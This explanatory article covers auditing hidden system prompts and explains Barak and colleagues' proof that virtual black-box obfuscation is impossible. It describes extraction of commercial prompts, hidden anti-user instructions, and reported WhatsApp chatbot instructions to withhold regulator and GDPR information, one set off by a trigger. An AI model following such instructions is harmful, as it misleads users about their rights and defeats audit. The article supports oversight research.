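# Auditing hidden system prompts: what the impossibility of virtual black-box obfuscation does and does not imply

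## What a system prompt is, why operators hide it, and what an auditor needs to know

A system prompt is a set of instructions that a company, called the operator, writes for a language model it deploys. The model receives these instructions before the user types anything. A language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that continues whatever text it receives. The system prompt turns a general model into a particular product, such as a shop's help desk or a coding assistant, by setting its role, tone and the subjects it should avoid. Users normally see only the replies. An auditor is a third party, such as a regulator, a contracted assessor or an academic researcher, who wants to check the instructions.

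Operators can keep a readable prompt secret, and researchers have built ways to replace it with an unreadable one that works almost as well. Cryptographers have studied a similar problem in software. Boaz Barak and colleagues proved in 2001 that no general method can scramble every program so well that its code reveals nothing beyond its behaviour. Whether this result helps auditors depends on what they are trying to find out and on how closely a prompt resembles a program.

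### How a model receives its instructions

Text enters a language model as tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, *p*(*x*ₜ₊₁ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ). The surrounding software picks one, adds it to the end and runs the model again, building the reply one token at a time. The choice is usually partly random, so the same question can get different answers.

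Pape, Mavali and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Obfuscation for Large Language Models*, write the input as a pair (*s*, *u*), where *s* is the system prompt and *u* is the user's message, and the reply as *M*(*s*, *u*). The model receives the pair as one sequence with labels in it. In the template for Meta's Llama 3.1 models, a marker and the word "system" come before the operator's instructions, and similar markers introduce the user's message and the model's answer. In an example from the paper, the system prompt contains an instruction to talk like a pirate, the user asks what Darth Vader says to Luke, and the model answers in pirate dialect. Anyone who saw that answer could guess the instruction, but most instructions affect the answer less visibly.

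The model first replaces each token with its embedding, a vector of *d* numbers that it looks up in a table. A prompt of *t* tokens becomes an array of *t* × *d* numbers. Operators can use two forms of prompt. A hard prompt consists of ordinary tokens, and anyone who holds it can write it out as text. A soft prompt consists of vectors fed directly to the model. These vectors may not match any in the table, so a soft prompt need not correspond to any text.

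*Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) describes a chain of command in which the model developer's rules come first, then the operator's instructions in the system prompt, then the user's requests. If a system prompt forbids copyrighted content and a user asks for a picture of Mario and Luigi, the model should refuse. Developers train models to follow this ranking, but models can still fail to do so.

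These prompts have become long documents. *AISPA* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a framework for reviewing system prompts, reports that the average prompt length in its collection of commercial products rose from about 9,000 characters in 2024 to over 30,000 in 2025.

### Why operators hide prompts and why others want to read them

Operators have a commercial reason to hide a prompt that took work to write, because anyone who sees it can copy it effortlessly. When a product is built on somebody else's model, the prompt may be most of what the operator owns. Pape and colleagues compare it to the source code of a software product. A prompt can also contain internal details, such as instructions for calling the company's other systems. Secrecy can also help prevent manipulation, since a person who knows the exact wording of a safeguard can look for a way around it. Neumann and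 colleagues accept this as a legitimate purpose of secrecy, along with keeping guardrails consistent from one conversation to the next. Some model providers recommend that their customers' products "respectfully decline" to reveal the prompt.

Operators often fail to keep system prompts secret. Users have extracted them word for word with carefully written messages, and according to Pape and colleagues this has happened to thousands of commercial tools.

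A prompt can also turn a well-behaved model against the person using it. One product's prompt in Lin and colleagues' collection contained the line "NEVER say you are an AI language model or an assistant." Another instructed a coding tool to assume that a command had succeeded whenever the expected output failed to appear. Lin and colleagues reviewed 88 products and found that 34 had at least one instruction that worked against users, counting an instruction only if all three experts agreed. The prompts came from public collections of leaked or disclosed texts, which probably over-represent products whose prompts are easy to extract, so the share among all products could be higher or lower.

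A system prompt can cause harm even without bad intent. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok adopted racist personas and produced hate speech, and the company blamed unauthorised changes to the system prompt. Users seem to want transparency about prompts. The 109 people whom Neumann and colleagues surveyed overwhelmingly favoured it, although a survey that first explains system prompts may well raise people's interest in them.

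The interests of operators and auditors conflict less than they appear to. Operators keep prompts secret mostly to protect them from competitors and hostile users, and these reasons are much weaker when applied to an auditor bound by confidentiality. Lin and colleagues propose such an arrangement, in which developers submit prompts to independent reviewers before release and the public sees only whether the product earned a certificate.

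### The WhatsApp help pages

An accident in October 2026 showed outsiders what a withheld instruction can look like. On 8 October, Redact, a company that sells software for deleting old posts and messages, noticed that WhatsApp's help pages contained text that never appeared on screen. Its staff read all 545 pages that the help centre links to and saved a copy of each. Redact's founder, Dan Saltman (2026), reported in *WhatsApp's Hidden Notes Told AI Not to Recommend a Regulator* that they found 102 hidden blocks on 80 of the pages.

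Two of the blocks mattered. The first was on the page about deleting an account. WhatsApp lets people delete an account only from inside the app, on their main phone, with their number still working, so someone who has lost the phone or the number can't do it. In a visible note, WhatsApp explained that it deletes deactivated accounts after 30 days and inactive ones generally after 120 days, or 365 in the United States. In hidden text below the note, it repeated the waiting periods for an AI and added three instructions. One was "Do not recommend contacting any Data Protection Authority, regulator, or supervisory authority." The others barred the AI from suggesting that WhatsApp could delete the account manually and from recommending a different phone with a working number. An AI that followed all three would have left a locked-out user with few options besides waiting.

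The second block, on the page about reporting and blocking, had a trigger, a condition in the input that activates an instruction. Once a user mentioned a lawyer, a lawsuit or a court, the AI was to stop citing WhatsApp's terms and privacy policy, say nothing about the company's liability and refer the user to a legal professional. It was also to avoid discussing privacy laws such as the GDPR, the European Union's data protection regulation, "including when a user raises them directly".

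Most of the remaining 100 blocks were harmless. They clarified commonly confused words, directed questions to the right page or described paid plans. One told the bot never to suggest entering a false age. A few resembled the two above. The Hacker News' *WhatsApp Hid Instructions in Help Pages* (2026) mentions one on the account-deactivation page that described waiting as "the ONLY correct answer" for a user who had lost their number. Cornelißen's *WhatsApp-Bot sollte Aufsicht verschweigen* (2026) reports that Redact also checked 300 Facebook and Instagram help pages and found no such notes.

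Both notes were still in place at 21:40 UTC on 15 October. By 02:08 UTC on 18 October all 102 blocks were gone, though the pages stayed up. Saltman published the findings on 19 October, and WIRED reported them the same day. WhatsApp told WIRED that the text was instructions for its support chatbot and that a bug, since fixed, had made it appear in the pages. A spokesperson said the company wanted its bots to give the best advice about WhatsApp and "not to offer legal advice".

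That explanation fits the second block better than the first. A support bot has good reason to stay out of a lawsuit. But, as Cornelißen objects, telling someone that a regulator exists is hardly legal advice. WhatsApp's own privacy policy for Europe names the Irish Data Protection Commission and the right to complain to it. Users have that right under Article 77 of the GDPR even if a chatbot doesn't mention it.

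The wording of the deletion note can be checked without relying on Redact, which sells a product to people who want their data gone. The Internet Archive holds a copy of the page from 9 October with the note and one from 18 October without it. Redact read the instructions but did not test the chatbot, so this evidence doesn't show whether any user went without hearing of a regulator because of them. It also doesn't show where the blocks entered the model's input. Rijo (2026) reports in *WhatsApp help pages hid 102 AI orders, one barring regulator referrals* that they sat near an element named "HelpContentGalaxyLLMInclude" in the page source. The name suggests that WhatsApp's software attached each block when it passed a help page to the model, which would make the blocks slightly different from a standing system prompt. The difference is small for an auditor because, by WhatsApp's own account,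 these were instructions from the operator to the model that users were not supposed to see.

### Withheld prompts, obfuscated prompts and the auditor's access

WhatsApp's note was a withheld prompt, meaning it was in plain English but the operator did not show it. One templating mistake exposed it, and anyone could then understand it.

An operator can obfuscate a prompt *s* by replacing it with some *s*′, a string of jumbled tokens or an array of numbers, chosen so that *M*(*s*′, *u*) stays close to *M*(*s*, *u*) for the messages users are likely to send. Pape and colleagues developed the technique to protect prompts from thieves, reasoning that a stolen prompt is worth little if the thief cannot read or adapt it, but it also keeps regulators from understanding the prompt. If WhatsApp had obfuscated its notes, Redact would have found 102 blocks of gibberish, and there would have been no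 story about data protection authorities. WhatsApp could even have truthfully given a regulator the exact prompt in use, and the regulator would have learned nothing from reading it.

However, an auditor can study a prompt in ways other than reading it, depending on their access. With query access, the auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. With inspection access, the auditor has the deployed prompt, obfuscated or not, and the model that runs it, and can take the prompt apart, change it and measure what happens inside the model.

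In the auditing literature, access is usually classified as black-box, grey-box or white-box, but the definitions vary. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, describes grey-box access as a partial view of a system's operations, such as the model's written reasoning and token probabilities. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses the term for possession of the deployment records, including the system prompts in force. An auditor who negotiates for "grey-box access" should therefore ask whether it includes the system prompt.

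Most outsiders get query access at best. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* describes the typical black-box investigator as an external regulator called in after an incident. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) reports that external researchers also have black-box access, and that competition is making companies more restrictive. Deeper access is at the developer's discretion, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*, and *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) finds that firms are reluctant to grant it. An operator that rents its model from another company holds the prompt but not the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), so an auditor who wants full inspection access may need permission from both companies.

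Redact had the text of some instructions but not the model, and it did not question the bot, so it did not have full access of either kind.

### What the auditor is asking

An auditor who asks "Did WhatsApp tell its chatbot to keep quiet about regulators?" has to split the question into three, because evidence that answers one may not answer the others.

The question of what the prompt says concerns its text, including wording and stated reasons that may never affect a reply. Suppose one version of the regulator instruction ended "because we do not give legal advice" and another "because complaints are expensive for us". The bot might answer every user identically under both. A data protection authority would treat the two very differently, but chatting with the bot might never reveal which one WhatsApp had written.

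The question *What does the system do?* concerns behavioural properties. To check the deletion note, an auditor would write to the bot many times as a user who has lost a phone and wants the account deleted, since replies vary by chance. The results would need careful interpretation, because a bot with no such instruction may not mention the regulator, and a bot with the instruction may still mention it. Triggers make testing harder, because a tester who never mentions a lawyer would not set off the second WhatsApp block and would see nothing odd.

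An auditor can judge a prompt correctly and still be wrong about the system, because the text may not be the prompt in use. Lin and colleagues faced this problem with the 88 leaked prompts they studied. When they compared collections maintained by different people, 50 of the prompts had a counterpart for the same product in another collection, and in 12 cases the texts overlapped by more than 90%. That agreement is decent evidence that the collectors didn't invent the text or record a model's fabrication, but, as Lin and colleagues say, it is poor evidence of what the operator is running today. Prompts can change within days. Neumann and colleagues document xAI adding and deleting instructions in the prompt of its "Ask Grok" function on 9, 12 and 15 July 2025, so a review done on 9 July would have been out of date by 15 July.

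An operator could also show the auditor one prompt and run another. In the WhatsApp case, the company may have done something milder by hiding an instruction it still uses. According to the company, the bug was that the instructions were visible in the help pages. Outsiders can confirm that the fix removed them from those pages, but not whether the support bot stopped receiving the regulator instruction in October 2026.

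## Virtual black-box obfuscation and the proof that it cannot work for every program

Inspection access is worth negotiating for only if the deployed prompt contains information that the replies don't reveal. The similar question for ordinary programs is whether a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that having its code is no more useful than querying it. *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, presented by Barak, Goldreich and colleagues at the CRYPTO conference in 2001, showed that no method can do this for every program. Their full version, published in 2010, contains complete proofs and a stronger form of the result.

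There were good reasons to expect virtual black-box obfuscation to be possible. Other people's code is hard to read even when nobody has scrambled it, and Barak and colleagues remark that "total unintelligibility is the natural state of computer programs". Theory also supported this expectation, since no general procedure can determine from a program's code whether the program will ever stop. A perfect obfuscator would have been very useful. Someone who discovered a fast way to factor large numbers could sell a program that breaks RSA, an encryption system that relies on factoring being hard, without revealing the method. A company could scramble the program that encrypts messages with its secret key and publish the result, so that anyone could encrypt a message that only the company could read. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman had suggested this approach in their original paper on public-key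 encryption.

### The three conditions

An obfuscator *O* is a procedure that takes a program *P* and produces another program, *O*(*P*), usually making some random choices on the way. It has to meet three conditions:

- *O*(*P*) computes the same function as *P*, so the two give the same output on every input.
- *O*(*P*) is at most polynomially longer and slower than *P*. There is a fixed polynomial *p* such that the length of *O*(*P*) is at most *p*(|*P*|), where |*P*| is the length of *P*, and whenever *P* stops after *t* steps, *O*(*P*) stops within *p*(*t*) steps.
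- *O*(*P*) has the virtual black-box (VBB) property. For every efficient procedure *A* there is an efficient procedure *S* such that, for every program *P*,

| Pr[*A*(*O*(*P*)) = 1] − Pr[*S*ᴾ(|*P*|) = 1] | ≤ ε(|*P*|).

In the formula, *A* is the adversary, which reads the scrambled code and outputs a single bit. *S* is the simulator, which is given only the length of *P* and the ability to send *P* inputs and read its outputs. The raised *P* denotes that access. Pr is the probability over the random choices of *O*, *A* and *S*. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the length of the input. The error ε must be negligible, which means that as the length *n* grows, ε eventually falls below 1/*n*, 1/*n*², 1/*n*³ and every further power, so 2⁻ⁿ is negligible but 1/*n*¹⁰⁰ isn't.

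If the inequality holds, having the code helps *A* no more than being able to query the program, because *S* reaches the same answer about equally often without the code. Anyone who holds a program can also time it, so to make the comparison fair, Barak and colleagues let *S* choose an input and a number of steps and learn either the output or that the program has not finished.

The length limit excludes a trivial solution, in which the obfuscator replaces a program with a table of all its outputs. The table would reveal only the program's input-output behaviour, but for a program that takes 128-bit inputs it would have 2¹²⁸ rows, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸.

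### Why a single bit is enough

Barak and colleagues considered more demanding versions of the VBB property. In the most demanding one, *A* may output anything, and *S* has to produce something that no efficient test can distinguish from *A*'s output. This version fails trivially because *A* can output the code it was given, which is a working copy of *P*, and *S* can't produce a working copy of a program that is hard to learn from queries. This failure wouldn't trouble a software vendor, since customers are supposed to have a working copy.

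When *A* may output only one bit, it can't output a copy of the scrambled code. It could output one bit of that code, but Zhandry (2016) points out in *Notes for Lecture 2* that an obfuscator might make each bit 0 or 1 with equal probability, and then *S* can do just as well by tossing a coin. The one-bit version is therefore a weak requirement, because the obfuscator only has to stop the code from revealing the answer to a yes/no question that queries could not settle.

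The negative result is strong because it rules out even the weakest version of obfuscation. An obfuscator that can't protect one yes/no answer can't protect a longer secret either, so Barak and colleagues' proof also rules out all the stronger versions. They note that obfuscators can't meet their definition even though it is already too weak for most of the intended uses.

### The proof with two programs

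A person who holds a program's code can run it and can also give the code to another program as input. The proof depends on this second ability.

Choose two secret strings, *a* and *b*, each made of *k* random bits. Then write two programs. The program *C* contains a secret input and a secret output:

*C*(*x*) = *b* if *x* = *a*, and a string of *k* zeros otherwise.

The program *D* takes the code of another program *P* as its input and tests it:

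*D*(*P*) = 1 if *P*(*a*) = *b*, and 0 otherwise.

With *k* = 3, *a* might be 101 and *b* might be 011. *C* would then output 011 on the input 101 and 000 on the other seven inputs. *D* would take any program as input, run it on 101, and check whether the output was 011.

Suppose somebody applies an obfuscator *O* to both programs and hands over *O*(*C*) and *O*(*D*). The recipient runs *O*(*D*) with *O*(*C*) as its input. Since *O*(*D*) computes the same function as *D*, it tests whether *O*(*C*) turns *a* into *b*. *O*(*C*) passes this test because it computes the same function as *C*, so the output is always 1.

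The recipient has not understood either program and still doesn't know *a* or *b*. Better scrambling would not help, because the argument requires only that the scrambled programs still work.

If we replace *C* with a program *Z* that outputs *k* zeros on every input, running *O*(*D*) on *O*(*Z*) gives 0 unless *b* is all zeros, which has probability 2⁻ᵏ. So the recipient can tell almost perfectly whether the program that came with *D* is *C*, which contains a secret, or *Z*.

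A person with only query access has a much harder time telling *C* from *Z*. They can send inputs to the unknown program, but *C* and *Z* differ only on the input *a*. They can also send programs to *D*, but only ones they have written themselves, and *D* outputs 1 only for a program that turns *a* into *b*. The code of *C* would pass this test, but they don't have it, and no practical number of answers from *C* would let them write an equivalent program. Barak and colleagues say the essence of all their impossibility proofs is that a program is "a succinct description of the function", and its holder can compute with that description.

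*D* has to run whatever program it receives, and some programs never stop, so Barak and colleagues have *D* stop after a fixed number of steps and output 0. They assume that *C* takes 10*k* steps on a *k*-bit input (the 10 is arbitrary). *O*(*C*) then takes at most *p*(10*k*) steps, and *D* can set its limit high enough to let *O*(*C*) finish. Without the bound on slowdown, an obfuscator could defeat the test by making *C* too slow to finish within *D*'s limit.

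### How many queries it would take

With queries alone, each guess has a 2⁻ᵏ chance of success. A query to *C* gets a non-zero answer only if the input is *a*, which is *k* random bits. A query to *D* succeeds only if the submitted program outputs *b* when run on *a*, and *b* is also *k* random bits, independent of that output.

Choosing later queries based on earlier answers doesn't help much. Until the first success every answer is zero, so the person learns only that the guesses so far were wrong, and could have written the whole list of queries in advance. The probability that at least one query on the list succeeds is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. Block (2026), in the lecture slides *CS 594*, gives the bound as 2*q*/2ᵏ for *q* queries. The factor of 2 arises because Block combines *C* and *D* into a single program, so each query has two ways to succeed.

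For *k* = 128 and a billion queries, the bound is

2 × 10⁹ / 2¹²⁸ ≈ 6 × 10⁻³⁰.

Someone sending a billion queries per second would need about 2.7 × 10²¹ years for the bound to reach one half, while someone who holds both programs needs only one run.

These numbers contradict the VBB property. *A* outputs 1 with probability 1 when it holds the scrambled *C* and *D*, and with probability 2⁻ᵏ when it holds the scrambled *Z* and *D*. The simulator's two probabilities can differ by at most 2*q*/2ᵏ, because its answers are the same in both cases unless a query succeeds. Under the VBB property, the simulator's probability would have to be within ε of the adversary's in each case. Together these facts give

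1 − 2⁻ᵏ ≤ 2ε + 2*q*/2ᵏ.

With *k* = 128 and a billion queries, ε would have to be almost exactly one half. An efficient simulator can send only polynomially many queries, so as *k* grows, 2*q*/2ᵏ shrinks towards zero and ε stays near one half. A negligible error would have to approach zero, so no efficient simulator can match *A*, and therefore no obfuscator for pairs of programs exists.

The argument works only if the secrets are long. In the three-bit example, eight queries would reveal everything about *C*. Any program that people can learn completely from queries is easy to obfuscate. The obfuscator can publish the program a learner would write from the answers, since that program contains nothing the queries didn't already reveal.

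### From two programs to one

An obfuscator normally scrambles one program at a time, so the proof has to work with one. Barak and colleagues join *C* and *D* into a single program *F* with an extra input bit that selects between them:

*F*(0, *x*) = *C*(*x*) and *F*(1, *x*) = *D*(*x*).

Someone who holds *O*(*F*) can make two copies and fix the extra bit at 0 in one, which gives a working version of *C*, and at 1 in the other, which gives a working version of *D*. Then they run the version of *D* on the version of *C* and get 1, as before. If *F* contained *Z* in place of *C*, they would almost always get 0. Querying *F* is no better than querying *C* and *D* separately, so the bound on the simulator still holds.

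Block's single, more compact program contains three random strings, *a*, *b* and *c*. On the input *a* it outputs *b*. If the input is the code of a program that turns *a* into *b*, it outputs *c*, and on anything else it outputs a symbol for "nothing". A scrambled copy of the program also turns *a* into *b*, so anyone who holds one can run it on its own code and read off *c*. This reveals a whole secret string, whereas the original argument reveals only one bit.

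This completes the proof for Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a program that accepts inputs of any length.

### Why circuits need another idea

A circuit is a fixed arrangement of AND, OR and NOT gates that takes inputs of a fixed length. Circuits should be easier to obfuscate than Turing machines because their input and output lengths are set in advance. Barak and colleagues show that an obfuscator for Turing machines would also provide one for circuits, so proving that circuit obfuscators are impossible rules out both.

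Running *D* on the code of *C* fails here because of the circuits' sizes. When the person fixes the extra bit in *O*(*F*), the two resulting circuits are equally large. A circuit has more parts than input bits, so the description of the *C* circuit is too long for the input of the *D* circuit. Giving *D* a longer input makes *F* larger, which can make *O*(*F*) larger still, so the description can remain too long. Two separately scrambled circuits avoid this problem because the designer can work out the maximum length of *O*(*C*) first and then build *D* to accept it.

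Barak and colleagues solve the problem by letting *D* test a circuit one gate at a time, without ever taking in the whole circuit. The new *D* contains *a*, *b* and a secret encryption key, and it answers three kinds of request:

- It gives out the bits of *a*, each in encrypted form.
- It takes two encrypted bits and a logical operation such as AND, and returns the result in encrypted form.
- It takes *k* encrypted bits and checks whether they decrypt to *b*. If they do, it outputs *a*.

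A person who holds the code of *C* first asks *D* for the encrypted bits of *a*, then works through the gates of *C* in order. At an AND gate, for example, they send *D* the two encrypted input bits and receive the encrypted result, which they use in the next gate. At the end they have the encrypted output of *C* on the input *a*, without knowing either the input or the output. They send this encrypted output to *D* to be checked. Since *C* turns *a* into *b*, the check succeeds and *D* outputs *a*. For a circuit with a million gates and *k* = 128, this takes 128 requests for the bits of *a*, a million for the gates and one for the check. Each request is short, so the size of *C* no longer matters.

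A person with query access can make the same requests but doesn't have a list of *C*'s gates. They can evaluate circuits of their own design on the encrypted *a*, but each has only a 2⁻ᵏ chance of producing *b*.

They might hope to learn *a* from the encrypted bits instead. Barak and colleagues prove that this fails too, even though *D* will perform any operation on those bits. In outline, they replace *D*'s real answers, one after another, with encryptions of 0. If a replacement noticeably changed what the person did next, the person would have found a way to tell an encrypted 0 from an encrypted 1, and the encryption scheme would be broken. Once every answer is an encryption of 0, the answers contain no information about *a*, and the person is left guessing. (Secure encryption needs fresh random numbers, while a circuit must always give the same output on the same input. *D* therefore computes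 random-looking numbers from the input it receives.)

Zhandry and Block teach a shorter proof that uses fully homomorphic encryption, which lets anyone compute on encrypted data without help from whoever holds the key. In 2001 nobody knew whether such encryption was possible, which is why Barak and colleagues had *D* do the computing. According to Zhandry's notes, the shorter proof doesn't need to assume homomorphic encryption separately, because a VBB obfuscator and some basic cryptography would be enough to build it.

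### The unobfuscatable family

So far the theorem leaves open the possibility that each obfuscator fails on a different program. Barak and colleagues go further and construct an unobfuscatable family, a set of programs that defeats every obfuscator. Such a family has three properties:

- Anyone can pick a random member efficiently, and the members are of reasonable size.
- Each member contains a secret that looks like random bits to anyone with query access.
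- One efficient procedure recovers the member's original code from any circuit that computes the same function.

Each member combines *C* and the new *D* with a third component. On the input *a*, this component outputs the full description of *D* and another random string, *c*. On every other input it outputs zeros. Someone who holds a scrambled member can separate the three components, as before, and use the gate-by-gate method to obtain *a*. Entering *a* into the scrambled *C* gives them *b*, and entering it into the third component gives them *c* and the description of *D*. They can then write out the original code exactly, in time roughly the square of the scrambled program's running time. Someone with only query access would almost certainly never find *a*, and could not tell *c* from a random string.

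Barak and colleagues had proved a weaker version in 2001, in which the secret is a single bit. Half of the programs in that family contain *C* and half contain *Z*, and the secret is which of the two a program contains. Anyone can work out the secret from any working code for the program, but someone who can only query it has at most a negligible advantage over a coin toss. *Endogenous Interpretation* (2026) still summarises the theorem as being about a property that people can recover from any implementation but not from queries.

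Barak and colleagues show that obfuscation is impossible for such a family even if the obfuscator has unlimited computing time, has to work on only a small (but not negligible) share of the programs, and knows in advance which one bit it has to hide and which procedure the adversary will use. They also extend the result to obfuscators that only approximately preserve the function, to very shallow circuits and to some programs that produce random samples.

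In this construction, the secret depends only on the function the program computes, so two programs that behave identically have the same secret even if their code differs. The original code is recoverable because the function completely determines it, which is not true of programs in general.

### What the proof assumes

The circuit proof needs a kind of secure encryption that exists if and only if one-way functions exist. A one-way function *f* is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Given *f*(*x*) for a random *x*, no efficient procedure can find any input that produces the same value, except with negligible probability. Multiplying two large prime numbers is a familiar candidate. A computer can do it quickly, but nobody has published an efficient way for ordinary computers to recover the primes from the product.

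Nobody has proved that any function is one-way. According to Quanta Magazine, this includes every function that cryptographers use in practice, and secure cryptography would be impossible without one-way functions. A proof would settle whether P equals NP, that is, whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) notes that this question was still open in November 2026.

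In October 2026, OpenAI refuted another well-known hardness assumption, the exponential time hypothesis. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a certain kind of logical formula. Under the hypothesis, every algorithm needs time 2ᶜⁿ for *n* variables, where *c* is some constant above zero. The new algorithm takes less time, but its running time still grows faster than any polynomial. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that the algorithm brings no comparable speed-up for NP problems in general. One-way functions only have to resist polynomial-time attacks, so the refutation doesn't rule them out.

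Some parts of the theorem don't depend on one-way functions at all.

| Result | Assumes one-way functions? |
|---|---|
| No VBB obfuscator works for all Turing machines | No |
| No VBB obfuscator works for all circuits, even with unlimited computing time | Yes |
| An unobfuscatable family of circuits exists | Yes |
| No efficient VBB obfuscator works for all circuits | No |

The proof of the last row uses the result in the second row but doesn't need to assume that one-way functions exist, because Barak and colleagues show that an efficient VBB obfuscator would itself provide one. Their argument uses a small circuit that outputs a secret bit *v* on the secret input *a* and 0 on every other input. The function *f* takes *a*, *v* and the obfuscator's random choices, and outputs the scrambled circuit. It is easy to compute because the obfuscator is efficient. Anyone who could reverse it would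 learn *v* from the scrambled code. But a person with only queries can hardly do better than guess *v*, and under the VBB property the code is no more help than queries. So *f* must be hard to reverse.

An efficient VBB obfuscator for all circuits is impossible whether or not one-way functions exist. If they exist, the circuit proof applies and there is no VBB obfuscator for all circuits. If they don't, there still can't be an efficient one, because it could be used to build a one-way function. An obfuscator too slow to be practical could exist only in the second case, in which there would also be no secure cryptography.

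### A contrived counterexample

Barak and colleagues call their counterexample "somewhat contrived". It reveals a secret when given a copy of itself, and programmers have no ordinary reason to write software that does this. One such program is enough to disprove the claim that an obfuscator can protect every program, but it isn't evidence that a payroll system or a spam filter can't be protected. Barak and colleagues leave open whether obfuscation could work for a restricted class that still includes useful programs.

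Restricting the class to simple programs would not help much, however. The counterexample is about as complex as a pseudorandom function, a basic component of encryption that produces random-looking output from a short key. A class too simple to contain the counterexample would also exclude much of the software that cryptographers most want to protect. Barak and colleagues also construct encryption and digital signature schemes that meet the standard definitions of security, yet anyone who holds a program that encrypts or signs with one of these schemes can recover the secret key. These schemes are contrived too, but they show that no obfuscator can protect every secure encryption scheme, so a designer would need to know more about a particular scheme than that it is secure.

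Barak wrote in an essay on the result's meaning that it had led to "some discussion, and some confusion". The paper proves that no method can meet one precise standard of hiding for every program. Barak and colleagues wrote that other ways of making programs unintelligible might still exist and help protect software, and they proposed two weaker definitions that their proof does not rule out.

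## What can still be hidden: equivalent programs and secret triggers

One of the two weaker definitions that Barak and colleagues proposed is indistinguishability obfuscation (iO). It drops the comparison between a person who holds the code and a person who can only send queries, and compares two programs instead. For every efficient adversary *A* there must be a negligible error α such that, for any two circuits *C*₁ and *C*₂ that have the same size *k* and compute the same function,

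| Pr[*A*(*O*(*C*₁)) = 1] − Pr[*A*(*O*(*C*₂)) = 1] | ≤ α(*k*).

Under iO, someone who receives a scrambled circuit and knows it came from either *C*₁ or *C*₂ can't identify which one noticeably better than by guessing at random. The scrambled circuit must still compute the same function as the original and be at most polynomially larger.

The unobfuscatable family doesn't rule this out, because extracting the secret doesn't help anyone tell apart two members that behave identically.

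If running time doesn't matter, iO is easy. The obfuscator goes through all circuits of size *k* in a fixed order and outputs the first one that computes the same function as its input. It gives the same output for *C*₁ and *C*₂, so even an adversary with unlimited time couldn't tell which was the original. This search is infeasible in practice because comparing just two circuits with 128 input bits by trying every input takes 2¹²⁸ runs of each. Goldwasser and Rothblum, in *On Best-Possible Obfuscation*, point out that a computer could do the search quickly if P equalled NP. Efficient iO could therefore exist without one-way functions, whereas an efficient VBB obfuscator would imply that one-way functions exist.

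### Two small programs

Take two programs whose input *x* is a whole number from 0 to 127, or seven bits:

*Q*(*x*) = 1 if *x* = 83, and 0 otherwise.

*R*(*x*) = 1 if *x* = 83, or if *x* = 40 and *x* is odd, and 0 otherwise.

The extra condition in *R* never holds, because 40 is even, so *Q* and *R* compute the same function. The programmer can make *Q* as large as *R* by adding gates that do nothing. If both circuits are then scrambled with an indistinguishability obfuscator, no efficient algorithm can tell the results apart or learn from the scrambled *R* that the original contained the number 40. The obfuscator also hides any unused instruction, and which of two methods a program uses when both always give the same answer.

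A software vendor might hide a serial number in each customer's copy of a program without changing what the program does. Barak and colleagues show that a customer with an efficient indistinguishability obfuscator could remove it. The marked copy computes the same function as an unmarked copy of the same length, so after obfuscation the vendor's detector would find the serial number about equally often in both.

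The definition gives no such assurance about the number 83, because a program with 84 in its place computes a different function and the inequality doesn't apply to the pair. This hardly matters with seven bits, since anyone can find the number by trying all 128 inputs. Trying every input is impossible with a 128-bit number, but an obfuscator could display that number and still meet the definition.

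Goldwasser and Rothblum give an example using decision diagrams, which are flowcharts that check the input bits one at a time in a fixed order. Each function has exactly one smallest diagram, and a computer can find it quickly from any reasonably small diagram for the same function. An obfuscator for this class of programs can therefore publish the smallest diagram. *Q* and *R* then have the same published diagram, which contains no trace of the 40. But anyone reading the diagram can see that it checks for the bits 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1 and 1, which is 83 in binary.

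### As good as any other method

Goldwasser and Rothblum wanted a clearer definition of what an obfuscator protects. Their "best-possible" obfuscator must produce a program that reveals no more than any other program of similar size that computes the same function. Formally, for every efficient learner *L*, there must be an efficient simulator *S* that can extract from any circuit *C*₂ with the same size and function as *C*₁ whatever *L* extracts from *O*(*C*₁).

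For efficient obfuscators, this is equivalent to iO. The simulator can obfuscate *C*₂ and run *L* on the result. Since no efficient algorithm can distinguish *O*(*C*₁) from *O*(*C*₂), none can distinguish what *L* extracts from them either.

This makes iO more useful than it appears from the decision diagrams. Suppose some other method *O*′ can hide the secret number in a 128-bit version of *Q* but produces a longer circuit. The owner pads *Q* to the length of *O*′(*Q*) and applies iO. Since the padded *Q* and *O*′(*Q*) have the same size and compute the same function, the result looks just as it would if the owner had applied iO to *O*′(*Q*). *O*′(*Q*) already hides the number, and applying iO to it can't reveal the number. The owner doesn't need to know what *O*′ is, as long as there is enough padding. The diagram obfuscator reveals the number because it is only the best among diagrams,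 and other kinds of circuit can hide more.

However, the guarantee is only relative to other programs for the same function. If every such program reveals a secret, as in the unobfuscatable family, the best possible one does too.

Differing-inputs obfuscation, the other weaker definition in Barak and colleagues' paper, also covers programs that behave differently on some inputs. It requires that anyone who can tell the scrambled versions of two programs apart could also find an input on which the programs differ, given any code for the same two functions. If nobody can find such an input, the scrambled versions would look the same.

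### Building an indistinguishability obfuscator

An obfuscator that works in reasonable time needs unproved assumptions about which problems are hard. Goldwasser and Rothblum show why with 3-SAT formulas. Suppose an efficient obfuscator gave perfect iO, so that even unlimited computing power couldn't distinguish the obfuscated versions of two equivalent formulas. To prove that a formula has no solution, one could obfuscate both it and another formula of the same length that plainly has none. If neither has a solution, they compute the same function, and some choice of random numbers makes their obfuscated versions identical. If the first formula has a solution, the obfuscated versions never match. The random numbers would therefore be a short proof that the formula is unsolvable, and complexity theorists doubt that every unsolvable formula has such a proof. Goldwasser and Rothblum extend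 the argument to obfuscators that are only nearly perfect.

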